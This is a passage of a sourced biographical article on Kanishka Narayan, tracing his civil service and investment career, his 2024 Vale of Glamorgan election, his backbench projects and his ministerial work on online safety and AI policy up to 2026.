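# Kanishka Narayan's career: civil service, technology investment, Parliament and ministerial office

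## Education, the civil service and technology investment, to 2023

Kanishka Narayan is a British Labour politician, the Member of Parliament (MP) for the Vale of Glamorgan in south Wales and, since 20 July 2026, the UK's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. He began as a civil servant under David Cameron's governments, advised companies on deals at the investment bank Lazard, took a business degree at Stanford University, and then worked for venture capital firms. He won his seat at the July 2024 general election. After about a year as an aide at the environment department, he became a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 September 2025, responsible for AI and online safety. Ten months later, a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and promoted him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level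 AI minister*, described him as the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet.

UK ministers hold one of three main ranks. A Secretary of State heads a department, controls its budget and sits in the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that settles government policy. Ministers of State and, below them, Parliamentary Under-Secretaries of State look after part of a department's work and answer to its Secretary of State. Narayan entered government at the lowest rank and is now a Minister of State in both the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He attends Cabinet by invitation. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, this gives him access to senior decisions without full membership, and more senior ministers in both departments keep the final say on spending.

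Narayan was a parliamentary private secretary (PPS) at the environment department. A PPS is an MP who works, without extra pay, as the link between a minister's department and other MPs, and is not a minister. In Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan*, he described himself as "the main interface between the department and parliament". He had to find out where fellow MPs stood on environmental questions and report back to the department.

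Official records contain very little about Narayan's career before 2024. His UK Parliament entry starts on 4 July 2024, the day of his election, and the government's biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, covers only his election and ministerial posts. The evidence for earlier years is mostly his own account, published in interviews, press profiles and event organisers' short biographies. The fullest interview is Coulter's (2025) *Ex-VC and Labour MP Kanishka Narayan*, for the start-up news site Sifted. The dates for each job come from an anonymous profile on a networking site, *Kanishka Narayan*. Its notes on several jobs are in the first person and look copied from his LinkedIn entry, which would make them his own words. The dates deserve some caution because the profile's headline lists him as a vice president of product management at Circle, a job that fits nothing else in his career,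 but they agree with what he has told interviewers.

### Oxford and the civil service, to 2016

Narayan moved from India to Cardiff at the age of 12. After a year at a state school there, he won a scholarship to Eton College, with a bursary that covered most of the fees. He then read philosophy, politics and economics at Balliol College, Oxford. His classmates included Yuan Yang, now also a Labour MP, and Mike Webb, an economist who later worked at the AI company DeepMind, according to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*. He spent summers working on rural development in India. As a student he also founded Attain Wales, a mentoring programme for Welsh state-school pupils hoping to enter leading universities, according to *Kanishka Narayan* (Priya, 2026), a profile that draws on his website.

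Most of the short biographies leave out his first government job. According to the networking-site dates, he was an economist in 2012 and 2013 on a cross-government review of open data, which public bodies release for anyone to reuse. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in a directory of investors, places the job at the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, while Priya places it in the Cabinet Office. The directory is probably right, since Dods Political Intelligence also lists him as an adviser to ministers in the business department at some point before his time at Lazard.

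Nearly every account lists Narayan as Senior Adviser at the Cabinet Office from 2013 to 2015 and Expert Adviser to the Environment Secretary from 2015 to 2016. There is decent evidence for both titles. *Kanishka Narayan*, a note on him by the think tank Centre for Cities from his time at Stanford, lists the same two, and it predates his parliamentary candidacy, which gave him a reason to promote his record.

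His duties in these posts are less clear than his titles. He says that at the Cabinet Office he advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet ministers on domestic policy. He held that job mostly under the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats from 2010 to 2015. "Advised" could mean that he briefed the Prime Minister in person or that he wrote papers that reached him through several layers of officials. The second is more common for a civil servant in his early to mid-twenties, as Narayan was then. He says that at the environment department he worked on long-term environmental policy and on oversight of the department. Priya reports that he helped draft the government's 25-year environment plan. Ministers published that plan in January 2018, a year and a half after he left, so he can only have worked on its early stages.

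As an "Expert Adviser", Narayan was an ordinary civil servant with a duty to serve ministers of any party impartially. He was not a "special adviser", the British term for a political appointee who may help a minister with party matters. This is how a future Labour MP came to work for Liz Truss, the Conservative Environment Secretary and later Prime Minister. He would not discuss her with Coulter, saying that civil servants learn not to talk about such things. Transformer quotes him calling the period as a whole a "tumultuous time" that showed him the flaws of the state and its "patchy instances of genius".

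Narayan left the civil service around the time of the referendum on EU membership. The vote took place on 23 June 2016, and Cameron announced his resignation the next morning. Narayan told Coulter that at nine o'clock, with the Prime Minister gone and the department in crisis, he was clearing his desk. When a colleague said it was sad to see him leave public service, he replied that he was definitely coming back. He gave this account nine years later, as an MP, but the date matches the networking-site profile, which also ends his civil service career in 2016.

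### Lazard, 2016 to 2019

Narayan then spent three years at Lazard, a financial advisory firm with offices in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Archie Norman, the firm's chair and a former MP, recruited him personally. Narayan told Coulter that he used to think of the City as "slightly dirty, morally questionable".

Firms like Lazard advise on large transactions for a fee. In mergers and acquisitions, the adviser to a company that wants to buy another estimates what the target is worth, works out whether to pay in cash or shares, and helps negotiate the price. The seller hires its own adviser. In capital markets work, the adviser helps a company raise money by advising on whether to sell new shares or borrow, on what terms, and from whom. Advisers therefore see many investment decisions up close, but the client makes the decisions and bears the loss if they turn out badly.

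Narayan says his clients included the boards of FTSE 100 companies (the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange), European finance ministries and the founders of technology start-ups. The Org's *Kanishka Narayan*, which reads like a staff biography from his later job at Clocktower Ventures, describes a more modest role, as a senior associate at Lazard working on mergers between financial technology (fintech) companies and fundraising by start-ups. Associates typically build the valuations and draft the documents, while more senior bankers lead the conversation with the board. Narayan therefore probably belonged to teams that advised FTSE 100 boards.

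Narayan had left the civil service for good by the time he entered venture capital, but some later profiles get this part of his life wrong. After his promotion in 2026, Outlook Business wrote that he went into banking and venture capital and only "later moved into public service" as an economist and adviser. That order cannot be right, because the ministers he advised belonged to the governments of 2010 to 2016.

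### Stanford, Atomico and the Labour Party

In 2019 Narayan left Lazard to study for a master's degree in business administration (MBA) at Stanford. He told Coulter that he had tried to predict what would drive the world in ten years' time, and had decided it would be technology rather than finance. While studying he also worked with Atomico, a leading European venture capital firm.

Accounts of Narayan's job at Atomico differ slightly. Centre for Cities calls him an "investor at Atomico", while The Org says he worked on European fintech. NFX and the networking-site profile both give his title as "Tech Capital Markets", which suggests he worked on how technology companies raise money, and not necessarily on choosing which ones to back. He held the post only in 2020, while studying for a degree. None of these sources lists an investment he made there, so it seems fairest to treat the job as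 a period of industry experience.

He stayed involved in public policy throughout. *Speaker Spotlight*, a biography from the booking agency AI Speakers Agency that cites his website, lists a visiting associateship at Centre for Cities, which studies urban economies, and a campaign called Help Your High Street, both in 2020. For 2021, it lists a place on an advisory panel at the foreign affairs institute Chatham House and a trusteeship at Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free guidance on debt and legal problems. Priya mentions national research by Narayan on households in severe debt.

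According to the agency's promotional biography, Narayan also advised Labour on economic policy and public service reform from 2016. He told Coulter that he had spent five years working on how to improve public services, by devolving power and money, using technology and running departments differently. His time in the civil service accounts for only about four years. The biography is weak evidence, but if its date is correct, the five years could run from 2016 to 2021, when he took a more formal job with the party. He may equally have been rounding up.

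That job was part-time head of technology policy in the office of the Shadow Digital Secretary, the opposition politician who scrutinises the minister for digital affairs and prepares the party's alternative policies. Labour would not win power for another three years, so Narayan advised on what the party should say and what it might do in government.

Sources disagree on whether he held this post before, during or after his time at Clocktower. Dods Political Intelligence says he led Clocktower's European operations "while also serving" as Labour's head of technology policy, and Transformer also implies that the two jobs overlapped. Priya writes that he supported founders in Silicon Valley and then "brought that experience back to Westminster" in the Labour job, which would place that job after Clocktower if those were the founders he met through the firm. His networking-site profile says,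 in the first person, that the Labour work came "before my venture role", and Coulter, who had interviewed him, gives the same order. The Org's biography also suggests this order, since it describes the Clocktower job in the present tense and the Labour one as something he "has also worked as".

The earlier date has better support, because it rests on what are probably his own words and on a biography from the time. Both jobs began in 2021, however, and a few months of overlap would conflict only with a strict reading of "before". If they did overlap, he was advising an opposition front bench on technology policy while looking for technology companies to invest in. That would not be improper in itself, and part-time advisers often have other jobs.

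### Clocktower Ventures, 2021 to 2023

Clocktower is a small Californian venture capital firm that focuses on fintech. Narayan set up its European operation and ran it for about two years as principal and lead for Europe. He described the operation to Coulter as low-key, with a very small team.

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes and other institutions, then uses it to buy minority stakes in young companies that are too risky for a bank loan. Most of these companies return little, so the firm depends on a few whose value multiplies many times before it sells its shares. Start-ups raise money in rounds, beginning with "seed" and continuing through Series A, B and C as the company grows. Narayan says that he invested from seed to Series C. The Org lists his duties as "deal sourcing, diligence, and execution" across Europe. Sourcing means finding companies worth backing,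 diligence means checking their accounts, customers and founders, and execution means negotiating the investment and completing the paperwork. A principal is usually senior enough to propose a deal and argue for it, while the firm's partners approve it.

Coulter names three companies in which Clocktower has invested: Carmoola, which finances car purchases; Gaia, which insures people against the cost of fertility treatment; and Melio, a payments and finance platform for businesses. The interview does not show that Narayan found these companies, decided to invest in them or put in his own money. Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) counts eight European companies that Clocktower backed between 2021 and 2024, in funding rounds that raised €83 million in total from all investors. Clocktower's own share must have been far smaller if NFX's entry for Narayan is a guide, since it gives his usual range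 as $100,000 to $1 million per investment. Carmoola's round of April 2022 was worth €32 million, of which a $1 million investment would have been about 3%.

Only timing connects him with particular deals. Carmoola's round, and one for the French company Rosaly in September 2022, took place during his two years as head of a tiny European office, so he was probably involved in both. His involvement with Navro, a payments company whose round closed in March 2023, is less certain because Labour chose him as its candidate for the Vale of Glamorgan early that year. Any round from 2024 came after he had left.

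It is also unclear when he left Clocktower. He told Coulter that he was there for about two years before he became a candidate, and the networking-site profile lists the job as ending in 2023. But in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan* (2026), he said of his AI investing, "I gave it all up when I became an MP", to avoid any conflict of interest. He became an MP in July 2024. He may have kept some financial interest after leaving the job and disposed of it on his election, or he may have been describing two events as one.

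### How much of it was AI, and how much was investment

Narayan has described his investments differently to different audiences. SXSW London's *Kanishka Narayan*, a festival biography from when he was an MP but not yet a minister, refers to "climate and fintech start-ups across Europe and the US". SXSW London's later biography, *Kanishka Narayan MP*, gives much the same description, even though he was by then the minister for AI. He told Eastern Eye in 2025 that he used to invest in AI companies across the US and Europe, and he repeated the point about AI companies in 2026. The networking-site profile lists all three fields, with AI first.

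These descriptions can all be true, because the categories overlap. A lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers is a fintech company and, on a generous definition, also an AI company. But the independent evidence favours the festival's wording. Tech.eu finds Clocktower most active in fintech and clean technology, and no account names an AI company that Narayan himself backed. He probably looked at many AI companies, like any technology investor in those years, but that is weak grounds for calling him a specialist AI investor.

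Narayan was a civil servant until the referendum of June 2016. He then spent three years at Lazard, advising people who were investing or raising money. His venture capital work lasted about three years, including a part-time spell at Atomico, and had ended by the end of 2023. Counting the advisory work at Lazard as investing would bring his investing career to about six years.

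## Election in the Vale of Glamorgan and work as a backbencher, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 on, anyone can check much of Narayan's account of himself against public records. Officials count votes, MPs have to declare large donations, and Hansard, the official record of Parliament, contains what he said there. These records are good evidence of what he said and the posts he held, but they show little about what his work achieved. For his largest local project, the evidence again comes mostly from him.

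### Selection and the 2024 election

Labour selected Narayan for the Vale of Glamorgan in early 2023, more than a year before the general election. The constituency runs along the coast between Cardiff and Bridgend, and Barry is its main town. Alun Cairns, a former Conservative Secretary of State for Wales, had held the seat since 2010. Narayan pointed out in Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan* that for 30 years the seat had always had an MP from the party that won nationally.

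In a short statement on Labour's candidate page, *Kanishka Narayan*, he introduced himself as a Barry resident, raised in Cardiff, who was standing "to undo the damage of thirteen years of Conservative government". His priorities were "good local jobs, safer neighbourhoods, our community first". These were common themes for a Labour candidate, and he did not mention technology, AI or his years as an investor.

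Narayan won on 4 July 2024 with a majority of 4,216 on a turnout of 61.5%. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Vale of Glamorgan on 4 July 2024*.

| Party | Votes | Share | Change since 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (Narayan) | 17,740 | 38.7% | −5.2 |
| Conservative (Cairns) | 13,524 | 29.5% | −19.6 |
| Reform UK | 6,973 | 15.2% | no figure |
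| Plaid Cymru | 3,245 | 7.1% | no figure |
| Green | 1,881 | 4.1% | −1.9 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1,612 | 3.5% | no figure |
| Others | 851 | 1.9% | no figure |

Labour gained the seat in 2024 even though its share of the vote fell. The constituency had new boundaries, so the changes are measured against "notional" results, which are estimates of how the 2019 election would have gone on the new map. On those estimates, the Conservatives had about 49.1% in 2019 and Labour about 43.9%. Labour's share then fell by 5.2 points, but the Conservатives' share fell by almost four times as much, which turned a Conservative lead of 5.2 points into a Labour lead of 9.2.

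Many of the lost Conservative votes probably went to Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. Reform won 6,973 votes, well above Narayan's majority. If just over 60% of those voters had backed Cairns and the rest had stayed at home, Cairns would have kept the seat. The count cannot show what they would have done, and some may have voted Labour or not voted in 2019. Still, Narayan owed his victory much more to the Conservative collapse than to any rise in enthusiasm for Labour.

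Narayan told Coulter that the polls had given him about a 90% chance of winning, but that months of meeting undecided voters had left him with "some paranoia". Some people on the doorstep named immigration as their biggest concern and seemed nervous about saying so to him. He said he told them that he probably shared the values behind the concern, and talked about those values.

The result made him the first ethnic minority MP for a Welsh constituency, according to Durrant's *Wales’s first MP from ethnic minority background shares ambition* (2024). He became vice-chair of the Labour Indians group and told iGlobal News, in *Passion for deep UK-India connection is strong within Labour Party*, that he led its work in Parliament.

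Narayan registered £55,500 in political donations after his election. Parallel Parliament's *Kanishka Narayan Financial Disclosures*, which reproduces his entries in the MPs' register of interests up to December 2024, lists £48,000 given to him directly and £7,500 given through the party. All of it came from individuals. The direct donations date from September 2023 to May 2024. New MPs have to register only the benefits they received in the year before their election, so the total may leave out money from the first months after his selection.

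The register also lists two foreign trips. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, paid £7,856 for him to spend five days in the United States in January 2024, comparing British and American policy. In November 2024 he went to India with a cross-party group of MPs to attend a conference on the oceans and meet policymakers.

### Speeches, questions and the environment department

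Narayan gave his first speech in the Commons on 17 October 2024, in a debate on the International Investment Summit, which the government had held that week to attract investors. By custom, an MP's first speech praises the constituency and the previous MP, and Narayan was generous to Cairns. He recalled a woman in Barry who had told him she would vote for Cairns, "the best Labour MP this town has ever had". The full text is in Parallel Parliament's *Women’s Changed State Pension Age* (2025), a page of his contributions named after a later debate.

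Narayan said he came to Parliament with "twin ambitions", greater prosperity and a deeper bond of dignity. He called the development of Barry, which Cairns had begun, his top priority, and he hoped for a centre of excellence in green energy at the former power station site at Aberthaw. By dignity he meant something close to relief from poverty. He said he had learned while delivering medicines as a volunteer that a pharmacist in Barry was giving out several times as many painkillers per patient as one in Cardiff. He attributed much of this kind of hardship to a lack of money.

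On investment, he argued that nobody of working age in Britain had seen a start-up grow into one of the ten largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. He said he knew the subject because he had "spent the last decade on the frontline of investment", backing people building AI, data and software businesses. This was an exaggeration. Ten years before the speech he was a civil servant in the Cabinet Office, and he had worked in investment for about six years, even counting his time at Lazard.

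His later interventions were often about work in the Vale. In December 2024 he asked Liz Kendall, then the Work and Pensions Secretary, what she was doing for people in Barry whose health kept them out of work. She replied that almost one in four people in the Vale were economically inactive, neither in a job nor looking for one. The rate was higher than in Wales as a whole. Kendall became his boss the following September, when both moved to DSIT.

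MPs can also send written questions to departments, which have to answer them in public. Asking one takes little effort and doesn't show influence over policy, but a long run of them shows what an MP cares about. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Narayan* counts 68. DSIT received 15, the Treasury 10 and the Ministry of Defence 9, together half of the total.

Several of his questions related to his earlier work as a technology investor. In February 2025 he asked the Ministry of Defence how it would buy more from British start-ups in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. The ministry replied that it was planning a new hub to help smaller firms sell to it, and that by June it would set targets for spending with them. On the same day the business department answered his question about employee share ownership in start-ups backed by venture capital. It described an existing scheme that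 lets smaller companies grant an employee options on up to £250,000 of shares over three years, free of income tax, subject to conditions. He also asked about net migration, the pensions of former coal industry staff and competition between vets.

UK Parliament lists two committees for his time as a backbencher. Both were bill committees, small groups of MPs who go through a proposed law line by line and then disband. The first, in May 2025, dealt with imports of dogs, cats and ferrets. The second, from June 2025, dealt with limits on what spaceflight companies owe the government if a launch causes damage. Parliament lists no select committees, which question ministers and investigate a department's work over several years. He therefore had no formal role in parliamentary scrutiny of AI policy before he became a minister responsible for some of it.

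Narayan became a parliamentary private secretary (PPS) at the environment department, Defra, within weeks of the election. He appears under Defra in the UK Government's *Parliamentary Private Secretaries* (2024), a list headed September 2024 whose file dates from 20 August, and again in the March 2025 list. By the November 2025 list, two other MPs held the Defra posts and he was a minister. The lists do not include the exact dates of his term, but they are consistent with about a year in the post, ending with his promotion on 7 September 2025.

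Narayan was parliamentary private secretary (PPS) to Steve Reed, the Environment Secretary, though some reports overstate the role. Bro Radio's *Narayan named junior science minister* says that he had been "a parliamentary under-secretary" to Reed, but that is a ministerial rank, which he first held at DSIT. A PPS makes no decisions for the department and is expected to vote with the government or resign. PPSs are also expected not to put questions to their own department, which probably explains why only one of his 68 questions, the one about vets, went to Defra.

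### AI in the Vale and at Westminster

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Its proposals included AI Growth Zones, areas that the government designates for data centres and helps with power and planning. Narayan wanted one in the Vale. He asked DSIT in writing how the plan would create good jobs and improve public services in his constituency and other rural areas. DSIT replied that the benefits were for the whole country and that the government would work with local authorities on the zones, but it made no specific commitment to the Vale.

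He tried again in the Commons on 29 January. Quoting the former Labour Prime Minister Harold Wilson, he asked the Treasury minister Darren Jones to bring back "the white heat of technology", including "an AI growth zone in the Vale of Glamorgan" (Parallel Parliament, *Growing the UK Economy*, 2025).

Narayan's argument for this was economic. He told Transformer that the gains from the last wave of software had gone to a few places such as London and Silicon Valley, and that AI's gains would have to spread more widely to raise overall productivity. He thought this was realistic because AI needs land and energy, which places outside the big cities can offer. But a data centre can use a great deal of land and energy and still employ few people once it is built. Ministers did create a South Wales zone that November (Welsh Government, 2025), but by then Narayan was a minister at DSIT himself.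 The zone includes a data centre site in the Vale, according to the Glamorgan Gazette.

His public remarks about AI in this period were mostly about growth, but he spoke about its dangers in late 2024 at the AE Global Summit on Open Problems for AI. He said that people who care about both catastrophic and more immediate risks should discuss them "not in an 'either or' [way] but in a 'yes, and' way".

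He also built Kanishka Kloud, a small software tool that shows the words an MP uses most in Parliament as a word cloud, with the most frequent words largest. Narayan explained in a video that he had taken his own speeches from TheyWorkForYou, a website that republishes Hansard, written a script to count every word, and removed filler words. His most frequent word was "vale". He then extended the tool to other MPs.

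Some of Narayan's colleagues reacted badly to the launch, Shipton (2025) reported in *Welsh Labour MP deletes fact that colleague hasn’t spoken in the Commons*. A search for Anna McMorrin, the Labour MP for Cardiff North, showed that she had not spoken in the Commons since the election. Soon afterwards, her name and those of ministers disappeared from the tool. An anonymous Labour source told Shipton that she was presumably silent because she was a whip, one of the MPs who organise their party's votes and by custom rarely speak. The source said that removing her undermined Narayan's message of transparency, and asked whether he could "just do a normal day's work".

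There was a reasonable case for removing her, since the website described the tool as covering backbenchers, and how little a whip speaks does not show how hard she works. But word counts also don't show constituents whether any other MP is useful to them. Narayan made the correction only after the result had embarrassed a colleague.

### All Hands on Tech

Narayan's main project as a backbencher was All Hands on Tech, a campaign he launched in March 2025 to bring 1,000 technology jobs to the Vale by 2030. Bro Radio reported that half were to be full-time jobs for experienced workers and half trainee roles for young people. He told the station he had wanted a "sharp, accountable, focused, and deeply ambitious" target because politicians so often make vague promises. The launch, at a college in Barry, included an AI workshop run with Google.

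The plan included internships. At the launch he surprised one sixth-form student, who hoped to work in finance, with two offers from investment firms, and he was trying to find a technology placement for another student. By August 2025, when Coulter's profile appeared, more than 50 technology and investment firms, including Amazon, the venture capital firm Dawn Capital and the AI video company Synthesia, had promised internships to state school pupils.

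The other main part was the Vale Startup Accelerator, a programme to help local people start businesses. UKTN's *MP launches ‘Y Combinator for Wales’ with 1,000 job mission* compared it with the Californian programme that has backed many well-known technology companies. Y Combinator invests $500,000 in each start-up. The Vale scheme was more modest, offering mentoring from Narayan himself, Google's free digital skills training, meetings with other founders, and a "Red Dragon Demo Day" where participants could pitch to investors. Narayan had emailed Michael Moritz, the Cardiff-born billionaire who used to lead the investment firm Sequoia Capital, to ask for support, but told UKTN he had not "managed to land it yet".

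Applications opened in May. Business News Wales' *MP Launches Vale Business Accelerator in First Stage of 1,000 Jobs Pledge* (2025) says that the scheme was free and open to anyone based in the Vale with an idea, even without a technology background or a finished business plan. This made it more like a local business advice service than Y Combinator, and that approach may well have suited the Vale better.

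Narayan told Coulter that reaching the target "could add a couple of percentage points in the labour market in the Vale". His estimate is a little generous but not absurd, since 1,000 jobs would equal about 1.3% of the constituency's registered voters and a larger share of its workers. It assumes that none of the jobs would have come to the Vale anyway, and it counts a trainee role as equal to a permanent job.

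Much less is known about what the campaign delivered. Its website had a running count of jobs created, which Shipton found stood at two in late April 2025, only a month after the launch and too early to judge a five-year target. The two internship offers and the firms' promises are documented, but none of these accounts covers how many pupils took up a place, how many businesses joined the accelerator, or whether the demo day took place. In his announcement on becoming a minister, Narayan said that the campaign had changed lives in "parts of my community", but he gave no numbers.

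His promotion interrupted the work after about six months. Transformer reported in September 2025 that both All Hands on Tech and Kanishka Kloud were offline while officials checked for conflicts of interest with his new job. The campaign relied on help from Google and Amazon, and he was joining the department responsible for AI and online safety. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry for Kanishka Kloud, last updated in March 2026, lists it as active, so it may have returned since.

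## Minister at DSIT from September 2025, and the move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026

Narayan joined DSIT as a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State on 7 September 2025, in the reshuffle that made Liz Kendall its Secretary of State. He replaced Feryal Clark, who left the government. Junior ministers spend much of their time presenting policies that more senior people chose, so his own influence over the next ten months is hard to judge.

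### The brief and the reasons for choosing him

The official description of his post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists six responsibilities: AI Opportunities, the AI Security Institute, the Intellectual Property Office, semiconductors, Tech for Growth and online safety. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Intellectual Property Office deals with patents, trade marks and copyright. Online safety meant overseeing the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to tackle illegal content and protect children. An independent regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act.

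Despite his title, Narayan did not cover all of the government's work on AI. Ian Murray, the Minister for Digital Government and Data, oversaw the use of AI in public services. When MPs and peers asked Narayan about this in February 2026, he said he was "definitely not responsible" for it (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

Observers thought Downing Street had picked him for his technical background and his interest in AI. Transformer reported that Clark had made little impression on AI policy, and that Kendall seemed less interested in AI than in other topics, which might leave her junior minister some freedom. Leo Ringer, a venture capitalist and former government adviser, said Narayan had understood his brief "from day one". Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had talked to him about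 AI misuse and loss of control over AI, and found him concerned and open-minded. Narayan's head of office had been a fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks. The favourable comments date from his first weeks as minister, and some came from people with good reason to stay on friendly terms with him.

### Online safety

Narayan first appeared before Parliament as a minister on 9 September, two days after his appointment. The Speaker's Conference (2025), a group of MPs looking into the security of candidates, MPs and elections, asked why platforms did so little about abuse of politicians. He said it was "day two on the job", but he already knew the law from working on the Online Safety Bill as a Labour staffer.

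He argued that Ofcom had ample power over illegal content, including fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But much of the abuse that MPs receive is legal, and in those cases he thought ministers had to weigh harm against free speech. Asked about American influence on the platforms, he talked partly about children's safety, and the Labour MP Clive Betts called his answer "a good attempt to deflect". Narayan followed up with a letter six days later. Beyond the Vote's *Letter, dated 15 September 2025, from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State* (2025) summarises it as a defence of the Act that acknowledged gaps on doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and on harassment by large groups of accounts.

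His clearest legislative result was a set of regulations that made cyberflashing (sending unsolicited nude images) and encouraging or assisting serious self-harm "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Both were already crimes, but priority status requires platforms to assess the specific risk of each one and take steps to prevent users from seeing such material.

According to Green's *What is illegal offline must be illegal online*, Kendall announced the cyberflashing change, and Narayan told the Speaker's Conference that the self-harm change was her main business that week. Narayan's job was to get the regulations through the Commons. The department published them in draft on 21 October (DSIT's *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025)). On 18 November he presented them to a committee of MPs, telling them that about 530,000 people aged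 18 to 24 had experienced cyberflashing and about 450,000 had seen self-harm content. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported the change, and it passed without a vote (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025)).

The regulations came into force on 8 January 2026, according to Wiggin's *Online Safety Act*. Narayan had told the committee that the new duties would take full effect only once Ofcom updated its codes of practice, which tell platforms how to comply. Ofcom (2026) began consulting on those updates on 24 March.

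At the November committee, Ben Spencer, his Conservative shadow, also asked whether the Act covered AI chatbots when they encouraged self-harm. Narayan replied that it covered chatbots that let users interact with each other or that search the live web. He said there was "no lack of clarity" for providers, and that the government would review whether other chatbots posed a risk. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that there was a potential gap, and that the government was seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to close it. He described the law the same way both times, but in November he understated the problem.

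Kendall led the larger political measures on online safety, including the announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. Dods Political Intelligence says Narayan led a Media Literacy Action Plan and contributed to the consultation on children's use of social media, for which he looked at Australia's age restrictions.

His most uncomfortable hearing was before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 April 2026. Emily Thornberry, its chair, asked about 1,300 fake accounts, created in Iran, that had posed as supporters of Scottish independence. Two other ministers had told her that DSIT was responsible for dealing with them. Narayan said that Ofcom enforced the law and then, when Thornberry pressed him, "I am the junior Minister responsible for it" (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). He could not give an example of a platform removing foreign interference under the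 Act, and offered to ask the platforms for data. The official beside him said that the platforms had published some.

He and Ofcom also disagreed about the legal threshold for action. Narayan called it low, since a platform needs only "reasonable grounds to infer" foreign interference. Thornberry read out a letter from Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who called it a high bar. This was a more serious problem than the missing example because Ofcom decides when to act against a platform, so its reading of the threshold counts for more in practice than the minister's.

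### AI policy and the missing bill

Narayan set out the government's approach to AI regulation on 10 December 2025, in his first debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs hold discussions without voting. He argued that regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". For example, equality law applies if an employer's software discriminates between job applicants, and data protection law applies if a chatbot leaks personal data. AI has so many uses that a single law could easily be too strict for some and too weak for others.

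Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on that kind of algorithmic bias and doubted that the existing rules would deal with it. Narayan offered to look at any gaps she found. He also said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that developers had used the findings to strengthen their safeguards (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)).

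He gave no date for new legislation. When he took the job, the technology industry expected a consultation on an AI bill within weeks. In December he said only that the government would keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation. When he was promoted the following July, officials still had not said when a bill would reach Parliament, according to Stanciuc.

At the human rights committee on 25 February 2026, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before anyone used it. He pointed to the legal conditions on automated decision-making, but accepted that most regulators act only after release. He saw the AI Security Institute as the answer, because it examines models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. The institute has no statutory footing, and he saw no need for one while it had better access to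 unreleased models than any other body in the world. Relying on that access could become a weakness if a developer withdrew it.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, then asked whether the government had finished a full review of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the question across the whole of AI. The government had found the chatbot gap by looking at online safety, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked their own areas. This was a weakness in his case, because regulating at the point of use works only if every regulator covers its own area.

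His emphasis had also shifted since 2024, when he had urged people not to choose between catastrophic and immediate risks. He still wanted the institute to study the most serious dangers, but he now spoke more about immediate harms. He had just returned from an international AI summit in New Delhi, where he helped launch the International AI Safety Report with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He told the committee that the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had been "a very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risk. He welcomed the move towards harms people already experience, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, ended the session by praising his competence and "deep knowledge".

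Narayan told the committee that his most important question was Britain's position in AI. He wanted the country to have enough computer chips, to buy them from several suppliers, and to build its own companies in the areas where it was strong. He had announced an advance market commitment, under which the government promises to buy new kinds of chips from British start-ups as they solve technical problems. A start-up can use the promised revenue to raise private money. One would expect such a measure from a former technology investor, though the transcript does not show who first proposed it.

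Much of what Narayan announced had begun before he became a minister. The government's November 2025 package of AI measures built on Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan from that January and on the summer's industrial strategy, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”* (2025). Dods Political Intelligence makes the same point about the computing infrastructure, university AI laboratories and support for open-source developers that he promoted. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, had adopted the Action Plan. Narayan's contribution was to carry out parts of it and to argue for it.

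### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Narayan did more to take the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the Commons than to write it. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to overhaul the rules on the cyber defences of essential public services (Kowalski, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Murray opened its first full debate on 6 January 2026 and Narayan closed it (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026)). From 21 January, Narayan answered for the government on the bill committee.

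Two of his answers there caused him trouble. On 5 February an MP asked why the bill did not protect school pupils' data. Narayan said that the bill largely left out public authorities because the government could improve their security without waiting for a new law. The MP looked into what the government had done and raised the subject again on 10 February (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026)).

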